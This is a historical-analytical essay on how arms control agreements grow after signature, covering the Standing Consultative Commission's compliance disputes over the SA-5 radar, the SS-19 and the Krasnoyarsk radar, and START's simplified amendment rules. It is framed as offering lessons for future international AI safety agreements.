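# How standing commissions and review clauses change arms agreements, and what they suggest for AI safety agreements

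## Narrow arms agreements and the ways they can change after signature

An arms control agreement is a bargain between states, often enemies, about which weapons they may build, test or keep. The United States and the Soviet Union signed many of the nuclear agreements, starting in the 1960s. Larger groups of states signed agreements on biological and chemical weapons and on stopping the spread of nuclear arms. Many of these agreements began by covering one class of weapon, or one place to test it, without restricting the rest of the rivalry.

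Negotiators often included provisions that allowed a narrow agreement to grow. A standing consultative body is a permanent commission of the parties that meets regularly to discuss implementation, doubts about compliance and proposals for change. A review conference is a meeting of all the parties, usually held every five years, to assess the treaty and agree on further steps. A renegotiation clause obliges the parties to seek a further agreement. Only some of these provisions led to stronger obligations. States have only begun to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for the U.S. Congress, notes a meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024. If such talks ever produce an agreement, it will probably be narrow, so it matters which provisions have helped earlier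 agreements grow.

### Why rivals begin with little

The oldest difficulty is verification, because a government will not give up a weapon if it cannot tell whether its rival has done the same. For much of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could check only by "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and SALT I, the first agreement on long-range nuclear forces, limited launchers rather than warheads. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes the working standard as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the treaty then before it offered "high confidence,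 not perfect confidence".

Domestic opposition also favours narrow treaties, since a treaty that asks for little gives critics less to attack. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so a minority can block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of arms control object to limiting American forces in exchange for a promise, and expect that without strict enforcement only the United States will keep its word.

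Rivals also disagree about what to negotiate. In 1967 the United States proposed strict limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and the Soviet Union answered that talks should cover offensive weapons too. A few years later the two had switched positions. According to the treaty history kept by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Moscow wanted a treaty on defences alone, while Washington insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive missiles. They resolved this by splitting the subject, and on 26 May 1972 they signed a treaty on defences and a separate Interim Agreement on offensive arms.

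A wide agenda can keep the parties from reaching any agreement. In talks that began in 2021, the United States wanted to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, and Russia wanted to add missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear arms. The talks ended in 2022 without an agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts. The invasion of Ukraine probably did more to end them than the agenda did.

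States also often settle for a looser rule when they are unsure whether they or others can keep a strict one, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance*. They think a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to the problem, though diplomats tend to deplore such results as the lowest common denominator.

### The agreements and the legal terms

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Main content |
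|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | since 1963 | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | since 1970 | No nuclear weapons for states that lack them; a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament |
| SALT I: ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1972–2002 | Two missile defence sites for each side |
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1972–1977 | Freeze on land-based long-range missile launchers, ceilings on submarine-based ones |
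| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | since 1975 | Ban on biological weapons, without inspections |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | 1988–2019 | No U.S. or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) | 1991 | 1994–2009 | Cuts in long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | since 1997 | Ban on chemical weapons, with inspections |
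| New START | 2010 | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side |

Under the law of treaties, a long time can pass between a treaty's signature and its entry into force. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out most of that law. The convention took effect only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, but many of its rules restate older custom. Ratification is the act by which a state consents internationally to be bound. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose, but has few other duties under it. The treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force. The negotiators can set any condition for this, and a demanding one can delay a treaty for decades. The complete nuclear test ban of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and by May 2025 only 35 had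 ratified it.

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty lawfully, on the treaty's own terms. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. A state also needs a legal ground to suspend a treaty. When Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the State Department called the step legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for it, but Russia still stayed away from the inspections and consultative meetings.

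The consensus rule, under which a decision is adopted only if no party objects, is optional. Under the United Nations convention, a conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote unless it decides otherwise by the same majority. States guarding their own weapons have usually preferred consensus because it gives every party a veto. In a commission with two members, each member has a veto from the start.

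### Four routes of change

The least visible way to change a treaty is to interpret it. Parties may agree after signature on what their text means, and anyone who interprets the treaty later must take that agreement into account. A commission gives the parties a convenient place to reach such an agreement. Chayes and Chayes call the power to interpret the simplest way of adapting a treaty. Their best example comes from finance, where the International Monetary Fund's governing body used this power to decide that the fund could attach economic conditions to its loans.

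Interpretation can loosen a treaty's obligations as well as tighten them, as happened under START. The treaty forbade adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a missile declared as a new type had to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. According to Podvig and Woolf, the START commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell it from an otherwise identical missile.

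Simplified change goes further and lets a treaty body alter technical rules by its own decision, without any state having to ratify again. The International Civil Aviation Organization can set safety rules for air transport this way, and many environmental treaties put technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote, often with a right to opt out. The commission under the ABM Treaty could adopt and revise regulations on procedures. This method is limited to matters the negotiators were willing to call technical.

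An amendment changes the treaty text itself and normally needs the same ratification as the original. In a treaty with many parties, it binds only those that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The old text still governs relations between a state that accepted the amendment and one that did not. Chayes and Chayes find the amendment procedure slow and easy for a dissatisfied party to block.

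The parties can also negotiate a successor treaty on the same subject. If the parties are the same, the older treaty applies only where it is compatible with the new one. New START took effect fourteen months after START expired, and a less detailed 2002 treaty lapsed the same day. An expiry date can force the parties to consider a successor, but it can't ensure that they agree on one. All the large nuclear cuts in the table came through new treaties rather than changes to old ones.

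### Telling growth from activity

Most of the documents that commissions and conferences produce do not change any party's arsenal. We can credit a mechanism with deepening an agreement only if we find that the parties accepted new obligations, that the obligations took effect, and that they would probably not have come about without the mechanism. New procedures for carrying out existing obligations do not count as deepening.

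The 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty shows how the test works. The original treaty allowed each side two defence sites, and the protocol cut that to one. The obligation was new and it took effect. But the two governments signed the protocol at a summit, and each kept the site it had already chosen, the Soviet Union at Moscow and the United States at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. NTI records the US site as inactive since 1976. The evidence for the third finding is weak, and the sacrifice was small.

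Disputes need a different test. They often begin with a compliance question, a formal query about whether an activity is allowed, made without alleging a violation. A mechanism settled the dispute if the activity stopped or both sides accepted an explanation. The red box case meets this test because Washington never treated the RS-24 as a violation. But the outcome let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed, so a settled dispute may leave a treaty weaker. The dispute over the American charge that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile was never settled. Washington made the charge publicly in 2014, Russia denied it throughout, and the missile was still in service when the INF Treaty ended in 2019.

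The hardest part is judging what would have happened anyway. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts see INF and START as results of the thaw between Washington and Moscow rather than causes of it. If so, the thaw may also have caused some of what a commission appears to have achieved in the same years.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars disagree about what bodies of this kind can do. The managerial school treats broken rules mostly as problems to solve by talking. Its best-known statement is the article by Chayes and Chayes, who argue that states rarely set out to violate a treaty. In their view, officials follow rules by default because reassessing the costs and benefits each time takes effort, negotiation has already fitted the treaty to its signatories' interests, and governments feel some obligation to keep formal promises. They attribute most violations to ambiguous wording,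 limited capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes.

More detail does not remove the ambiguity. The 1963 test ban had five articles on two or three pages, while START was the size of a telephone book, and precise rules create their own loopholes. In the 1980s the Pentagon had a legal unit check each test of its planned space-based missile defence against internal rules meant to keep the tests within the ABM Treaty. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests checked in the same way. States may also lack the capacity to comply. After 1991, several of the states that replaced the Soviet Union may not have had the money and skill to destroy weapons as START required. The managerial remedy for such problems is consultation, technical help and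 more openness.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a good compliance record proves little. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at school concerts, finds no more of them in the district that cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals picked easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with. A fair comparison therefore has to hold depth constant, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

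Their formal argument uses tariffs. Suppose two states agree to cut tariffs by some amount *r*. Cheating for one period brings an extra gain *g(r)*, and keeping the treaty brings a benefit *b(r)* in every period compared with no cooperation. If the other side answers cheating by suspending the treaty for *T* periods, and each state values the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one, the treaty holds when

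*g(r)* ≤ *b(r)* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

As the cut gets larger, the temptation on the left grows faster than the benefit on the right, so *T* has to rise. In their example, both tariffs start at 100 percent and *δ* is 0.95. Two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 percent, and punishment that never ends can sustain a cut of about 37 percent, but no deeper. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and don't apply directly to missiles, but deeper cuts require longer punishment fairly generally wherever each side would gain by cheating alone.

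The early arms agreements fit the argument well. SALT I froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, which never entered into force, would have let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Such limits were easy to keep, but the interwar Washington Naval Treaty required much more, and cheating followed. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to put down to unclear drafting.

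INF and START are difficult cases for Downs and colleagues, who concede that both treaties required deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the comparison is misleading because its baseline is the earlier behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer exists. That reply works better for START than for INF, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and had finished carrying out by 1991. Downs and colleagues also admit that their best evidence that enforcement increases with depth comes from trade and European integration.

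Both sides hold that states write loose agreements when they doubt that strict ones will be kept, but they disagree about whether consultation alone can turn a loose agreement into a strict one. Enforcement can work without a court or a sanctions committee. Downs and colleagues expect the most effective kind to be decentralised, and in arms control it mostly consists of the other side's ability to respond. Podvig and Woolf note that American and Russian negotiators designed their treaties to withstand a significant violation long enough for the injured party to respond.

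If Chayes and Chayes are right, a commission that meets often and shares information should settle most disputes and gradually make stricter rules possible. Downs and colleagues' argument implies that it will handle small questions well but stall when real military advantage is at stake, unless cheating is punished. Podvig and Woolf examine three disputes and argue that the most important factor was whether both governments still wanted the treaty.

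## The Standing Consultative Commission and the disputes it handled, 1972 to 1989

The United States proposed a permanent commission to handle problems in carrying out any future agreement at the opening round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in late 1969. The Soviet Union accepted, well before the two sides agreed on what to limit. They set up the Standing Consultative Commission for the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement of 1972. The INF Treaty, START and New START each had a similar commission.

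The commission's first years are unusually well documented because senators questioned its first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, in closed session in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the declassified transcript, the commission's regulations, and a State Department report on the compliance questions each side had raised.

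### The charter and the privacy rule

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty listed seven things for the parties to do in the commission:

- (a) consider questions about compliance, and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- (b) provide, voluntarily, whatever information either party thinks necessary for confidence in compliance;
- (c) consider questions about unintended interference with national technical means;
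- (d) consider changes in the strategic situation that bear on the treaty;
- (e) agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling missile defence systems where the treaty requires it;
- (f) consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) consider proposals for further measures to limit strategic arms, meaning long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them.

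Only function (e) committed the parties to agree on anything. The others required them only to consider a subject or allowed them to volunteer information. But functions (f) and (g) gave them a way to move from a narrow treaty to wider ones. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, so, as Buchheim pointed out, the two governments would always have a place to keep discussing limits on strategic weapons.

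A memorandum of 21 December 1972 created the commission and also made it responsible for a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It required at least two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call an extra one. On 30 May 1973 the commissioners signed their regulations, nine short paragraphs that nobody had amended by 1979. The commissioners took turns presiding, told each other in advance, where possible, what they meant to raise, and could write to each other between sessions. The regulations set no deadline for answering a question and provided for no arbitrator.

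Paragraph 8 required the commission to conduct its proceedings in private and forbade it to publish them without "the express consent of both Commissioners". Buchheim thought this rule accounted for a good part of the commission's success. Graybeal said it let a government ask about an ambiguous event without outsiders concluding at once that the other side had broken the treaty. But he also told the senators that the negotiators of paragraph 8 had understood that neither commissioner could stop the American government from publishing if it thought that served the national interest. The United States did so in February 1978 with a paper on compliance, and the Soviet side objected the next month. The Soviet side had also complained about American press articles alleging violations that appeared before a session in 1975.

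Six congressional committees received the understandings that the two sides reached in the commission, but not the minutes of the American working group that decided what to raise there. This worried Senator John Glenn because the administration was then spending heavily to win support for SALT II, and he doubted that any president would want to bring up a major violation soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered suspicion would harm the treaty more than raising the question early.

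### How a question reached Geneva

Each side had a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missile and space programmes, and his deputies were generals. General G. I. Ustinov led the Soviet side until March 1979, with the diplomat Victor Karpov as his deputy. The two sides met in Geneva, usually alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Regular sessions lasted five to eleven weeks, according to the dates in the CIA's short official history, *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The press was normally told when a session opened and closed, and given the date and place of each meeting.

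The president decided which questions the American commissioner would raise. A question began when intelligence analysts noticed something that might conflict with an agreement. An interagency working group under the National Security Council then reviewed the evidence and set out options for the president. Buchheim described few fixed criteria. Each question had to relate to the terms of an agreement, and Washington avoided questions that were trivial, would expose intelligence sources, or would tie up more intelligence resources than the subject deserved. The process was otherwise ad hoc. A senior intelligence officer served on the delegation to make sure the wording of a question did not reveal how the United States had learned of the activity.

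Moscow controlled its commissioner just as closely, as the minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) illustrate. On 18 June 1974 the two sides were waiting for Soviet wording for a paragraph on which shipyards could dismantle old submarines. Karpov telephoned Graybeal at 10.30 that night, and half an hour later, at the Soviet mission, Ustinov read out the text he had just received from Moscow. Graybeal accepted it with a small change, and they initialled the finished documents in the early hours. The Americans planned to tell their press officer how long the sides had met on each day but not the time of day, to avoid speculation.

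The commission spent only a small fraction of its time on compliance questions. According to Buchheim, it spent most of its time on the details of implementation, and the Soviet side insisted that the compliance questions cover Soviet and American activities roughly equally. If Soviet activities began to dominate the agenda, Soviet officials would find an American activity to ask about.

### Procedures, protocols and a review

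The commission's main achievement of the decade was a set of rules for getting rid of weapons. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines if it retired older launchers in exchange, but didn't specify how to retire them. Under the 1974 procedures, returning a dismantled launcher to use should take about as long as building a new one, and satellites should be able to detect the attempt. For a missile silo, this meant removing the missiles and launch equipment, dismantling or destroying the doors and the launch tube, and leaving the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. The work had to be finished within four months of the replacement submarine starting sea trials. Twice a year, at the start of a regular session, each side reported how many launchers it had dismantled.

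Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, the two foreign ministers, signed the procedures in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Graybeal estimated that the United States had obtained about 80 percent of what it first asked for. He considered the procedures as binding as any other international agreement, but the administration sent them to Congress only for information because they contained no new limits. For the same reason they don't count as deepening, although the four-month deadline was an obligation that the Interim Agreement did not contain.

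The commission's other results were more modest. In October 1976 the commissioners signed a protocol on replacing missile defence components and on the single change of site that each country could make under the 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty. In 1975 and 1976, on American initiative, the commission also drafted a protocol that sped up the urgent notifications the two governments had promised each other in the 1971 agreement on nuclear risk. Buchheim dated its entry into force to 30 March 1977, but an official history in the same Senate volume gives September 1976. The commission also carried out the ABM Treaty's first five-year review, which ended in November 1977 with a joint communiqué and no amendment.

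### The SALT I compliance questions

The United States first raised compliance questions at a special session it requested in early 1975, and by 1979 it had raised eight. Graybeal thought four of them mattered most, and the one he placed first concerned a radar.

The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise build a missile defence while calling it protection against aircraft. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking long-range missiles in flight. The Soviet Union might have been upgrading the system or only using the radar to take measurements at a test range. Soviet officials replied that they had never tested an air defence radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not restrict the use of radars for range safety or measurement. They could point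 to an American statement of April 1972 that exempted radars used for those purposes. Soon after the exchange, the tracking stopped.

The commission then worked on the ambiguous phrase, and in November 1978 the commissioners initialled an agreed statement on what counted as testing in an ABM mode. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) set out how the two sides understood it. Radars built and used purely for measurement were exempt, but the most powerful phased-array ones, which steer their beams electronically, could be located only at missile defence test ranges. A missile that passed through a radar's field of view did not count as tracked for that reason alone. The parties applied these definitions from the day the commissioners initialled them.

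The second question concerned silos. The Interim Agreement's freeze covered land-based launchers begun after 1 July 1972, and in 1973 the United States found the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design, which American officials called III-X silos, at its missile bases. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, put their number at about 150 and noted that they had the cylindrical shape and suspension equipment of missile silos. The Soviet Union said they were hardened launch control posts. The United States came to accept this as more intelligence came in, and it closed the matter in early 1977 without any change to the silos, though it continued to watch the sites. Even the Heritage Foundation found it implausible that the Soviet Union would try to hide 150 illegal missiles, although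 it asked whether the old control posts had been dismantled.

The dispute over the SS-19 missile ended much less well for the United States. The Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation therefore declared unilaterally, on the last day of the 1972 talks, that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The largest light missile was then the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of about 69 cubic metres. The SS-19 that began to replace it had a volume of roughly 100 cubic metres, by the Heritage Foundation's figures. A separate understanding limited increases in silo dimensions to 10 or 15 percent, but increasing both depth and diameter by 15 percent increases a silo's volume by 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

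Graybeal believed that Soviet negotiators had refused to define a heavy missile in 1972 because they already knew how large their next missile would be. When the United States raised the SS-19 in early 1975, it could complain only that the missile was inconsistent with a unilateral American statement, which did not bind Moscow. The commission soon dropped the subject because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating the line between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal feared that if both forums discussed it, Washington would "buy the same horse twice". The SALT II negotiators eventually made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles, so the Soviet Union kept it.

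The last of the four cases was the only one Graybeal called a clear violation. By early 1976 Soviet shipyards had launched enough new submarines that the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 older launchers, and it had missed the four-month deadline on 41 of them. Before the Americans could raise this in Geneva, the Soviets admitted the delay. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then.

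According to the State Department report, the Soviet Union met both conditions. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that it did not scrap the launchers until October. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule", and the executive branch deleted what he said next from the published transcript. A CIA official testified that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more operational launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Together, Anderson's report and this testimony suggest that the Soviet Union missed the commission's deadline but stayed within the limit the deadline was meant to protect.

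The remaining American questions were smaller:

| What the United States asked about | What followed |
|---|---|
| Growing concealment of Soviet missile programmes in 1974 | By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw the concealment expanding |
| A new missile defence radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula in 1975 | The sides agreed that Kamchatka was an existing test range and clarified how a party could establish a new one |
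| A large net over a test silo in 1977 | The Soviet Union denied that the rules applied, then removed the net |
| An inaccurate Soviet report that it had properly dismantled surplus test launchers | Washington asked for more care in future reports |

The Soviet Union also asked questions, several of them apparently in retaliation for American ones. One concerned 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which had been out of use since 1966. Graybeal thought only one Soviet concern was legitimate, and it involved shelters over Minuteman missile silos. From 1973, while modernising the silos, the United States covered some of them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres), around four times the size of the largest it had used before. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. American officials answered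 that the shelters were there to keep out the weather.

In early 1977 the United States nonetheless reduced the shelters by almost half. The Soviet Union complained that they still blocked its satellites, and the United States replied that it had done enough. Soviet negotiators raised the complaint again in the SALT II talks in November 1978, linking it to the problem of distinguishing silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. So the commission got a partial concession, and the United States conceded the rest only after the issue had become part of a larger bargain.

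Buchheim told Senator Charles Percy in a written answer that, in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. That fairly describes the SA-5 and III-X silo cases, but not the SS-19 case. The record does not establish why the SA-5 tracking ended. Soviet officials may have ordered a halt because of the American question, or the engineers may have collected the data they needed.

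### A divided Washington and the 1985 understanding

The commission's standing in Washington fell after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. Everard's thesis on the period, *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that its role was "heavily downplayed" through Reagan's first term. The administration also began to make its accusations in public. In April 1983, the journalist Peter Pringle wrote in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* that the administration was abandoning a decade of successfully settling disputes in private.

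By 1985, American agencies could hardly agree on what to say in Geneva. In the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), which contains the options for that autumn's session, an intelligence official described the executive branch as "highly fractured" over the commission and said it had been for several years. The president had to decide whether to raise each of seven subjects at all.

Even a routine Soviet proposal divided the U.S. agencies. Moscow had asked to add a second method of dismantling submarine launchers, one the two sides had worked out in 1979. The State Department wanted to accept in exchange for rules on dismantling bombers, which might settle a dispute over Soviet numbers. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to refuse. They argued that the new method would help the Soviet Union turn old missile submarines into attack submarines, and that adopting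 it would suggest that the United States meant to observe SALT II for years despite Soviet violations. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency preferred to delay an answer. The commission had completed the whole set of dismantling rules in 1974 after about a year of work.

The Standing Consultative Commission did produce an agreement in these years. In its *Common Understanding* (1985), which the commissioners signed on 6 June, each party agreed to stop operating air defence equipment at a missile defence test range while it was firing long-range missiles towards the range or launching interceptors there. Operating the equipment during these launches could hide a test of an air defence system against missiles, which was also the concern in the SA-5 question ten years earlier. A party could still operate the equipment if a hostile or unidentified aircraft suddenly appeared, but it then had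 to explain itself to the other party within thirty days.

This was a new restriction, and it took effect on signature without ratification. It comes closer to deepening than anything else the commission did in the period, though it affected only the timing of tests and took no weapon out of service. In the same session, the commissioners signed another understanding on the 1971 nuclear risk agreement. An American official told reporters that the two documents "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

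The understanding regulated future tests but did not settle the argument over past ones. In the *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, the senator asked for a formal finding that earlier simultaneous testing had been an outright violation. The administration had found only that a violation was highly probable.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission's most serious dispute was also about a radar, and this time the treaty text was fairly clear. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could follow warheads over the national territory and guide interceptors towards them, providing part of a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, that did not face outward. Podvig and Woolf report that Soviet planners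 chose the site for convenience and apparently put that ahead of the treaty.

American officials brought up the radar in the commission in 1983 and published their finding in a compliance report in 1984. The main Soviet defence was that the radar was for tracking satellites. This defence was shrewd because an agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted space-tracking radars from its limit on powerful phased-array radars. Satellite images could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but its purpose was harder to prove. Soviet representatives also suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal.

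The US government itself was wary of judging radars by their appearance. It instructed a delegation, apparently the one to the 1988 treaty review, to tell the Soviet side that comparing physical features would give only ambiguous results in distinguishing missile defence radars from early-warning ones (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*).

Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar clearly belonged to the early-warning network and could not have usefully directed a missile defence. The United States did not need to build anything in response. It pursued the matter partly because an open breach of one treaty raised doubts about the others, and partly because evidence that Moscow was already violating the ABM Treaty helped Reagan answer opponents of his Strategic Defense Initiative. This plan to defend American territory against missiles, which he had just announced,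 was itself incompatible with the treaty.

Moscow replied with accusations about new American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of them on the periphery of the United States. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in this complaint, but the Soviet Union never managed to make the two charges cancel out. Although the American agencies quarrelled on other matters, the 1985 options paper lists the Krasnoyarsk radar among the subjects on which they had a common approach, and they had also agreed on how to answer the complaints about Thule and Fylingdales.

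The Soviet case weakened in 1987, when Moscow let three members of the U.S. Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for running a missile defence, but they concluded that its location and orientation violated the treaty, and they doubted it would be much use for tracking satellites. Soviet representatives had to concede in the commission that it would not be much use for tracking. At some point the Soviet Union offered to freeze construction or convert the radar to another use. The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle it completely, and repeated the demand at the 1988 treaty review and in high-level meetings.

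The commission did not end the dispute. By 1989 the two governments were well advanced in negotiating START, and American officials reportedly warned that it would be hard to conclude the treaty, or to get the Senate's consent, while the radar stood. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made nuclear disarmament an important part of his programme, agreed in a letter to President George H. W. Bush to dismantle the radar.

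A year earlier, Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, had counted Krasnoyarsk among the problems the commission failed to resolve. They thought such disputes had contributed to Reagan's decision in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons. Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with starting the discussion and helping the two sides agree on the facts, long before they agreed on whether there was a violation. That probably made it easier for Gorbachev to concede once he had a reason to. But his reason was START, and the American warning is closer to the decentralised enforcement that Downs and colleagues describe than to consultation.

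### Whether privacy buried violations

The suspicion that private talks would hide Soviet cheating predated the Reagan administration. In *Reader's Digest* in the late 1970s, Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, accused Moscow of flagrantly violating its treaties. At the 1979 hearing, Senator Edmund Muskie said the public would more readily believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with everything.

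Senator James McClure (1984) presented the history of Soviet violations on the Senate floor in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*. In a December 1985 report, quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan found a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance" despite extensive exchanges in the commission. According to a secret study from the period, now in the Reagan Library, the United States rarely succeeded in stopping breaches it had verified, with the removal of Soviet weapons from Cuba in 1962 a notable exception.

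That verdict fits the SALT I cases poorly, partly because it overlooks that Washington in the 1970s usually raised an issue before concluding that anyone was in breach. The SA-5 tracking and the net over the test silo were both still ambiguous when American officials raised them, and both ended. The Soviet Union also corrected its one clear breach, the late dismantling. Critics have a stronger case on the SS-19, which increased the Soviet threat to American missile silos. But the agreement did not define a heavy missile, and the commission could not have supplied a definition without Soviet consent.

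Krasnoyarsk also weakens the defenders' case. Buchheim told the senators that Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in confidence, including the word "cheating", but would not take it "out in the street". Yet the Soviet Union gave way over Krasnoyarsk after a five-year public quarrel. The visit by the members of Congress, which produced a public technical assessment, seems to have helped. Podvig and Woolf cite a 1986 article by the arms control specialist Gloria Duffy on how the administration had redefined Soviet "violations", and they treat the public accusations as partly a campaign of political pressure. Even so, they conclude that American firmness over the radar probably helped protect the ABM Treaty.

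Privacy therefore seems to have mattered most while a question was still open, because it let a government change its conduct without admitting guilt. It helped less once one side had firm evidence and the other had committed itself to a denial. The main difference between 1983 and 1989 was the state of relations between the two governments.

### Further limits

Neither government used function (g) to negotiate further limits. *SCC*, a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observes that neither side had until then chosen to negotiate or amend an agreement in the commission, and nothing in the record through 1989 suggests that this changed. The commissioners signed agreements on missile defence in 1997, which the Acronym Institute documented, but those concerned the existing treaty.

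This was partly deliberate. Graybeal advised keeping the commission apart from the negotiations on new treaties, so that negotiators would not leave it their unsolved problems. But he suggested that it could amend existing agreements, or take on urgent bilateral matters, if the next round of talks became too complicated. The governments kept such decisions for their negotiating delegations and their leaders. When the SS-19 question became a question of a new limit, they moved it out of the commission. The leaders likewise agreed the 1974 cut in missile defence sites at a summit, and the commission spent part of the next two years writing the procedures for moving a site.

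## Changing a treaty's technical rules without a new ratification

The dismantling rules of 1974 bound both governments without a Senate vote because they contained no new limits. Later negotiators wrote this practice into treaties. They kept the main obligations in the articles and put the technical rules in protocols or annexes that a treaty body could revise through a simplified procedure, which can save years.

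### The clauses in START and New START

Article XV of START (text reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor) let the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission agree on "such additional measures as may be necessary" to make the treaty more viable and effective. The rule on changing the text was narrower. The *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* (1991), as published by the U.S. Department of State, let the parties use the commission to change that protocol without the amendment procedure only where the changes "do not affect substantive rights or obligations". New START, in full the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, repeated these words in Article XV(2) and applied them to its whole Protocol, which held the definitions, the database and the rules for inspections and notifications.

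So the parties could change the ceiling of 1,550 warheads only by amending the treaty, but the commission in Geneva could change the list of instruments inspectors were allowed to carry. Neither treaty defined "substantive", and no outside body could rule on whether a change was substantive, so if both governments called it procedural, only their own legislatures could object.

After the Soviet Union broke up, START had five parties, and its commission needed a way to bind those that missed a session. Once the United States and at least one other party had signed an agreement, the rest had thirty days to object. A party that stayed silent counted as having consented, unless a signatory had exempted the agreement from this rule.

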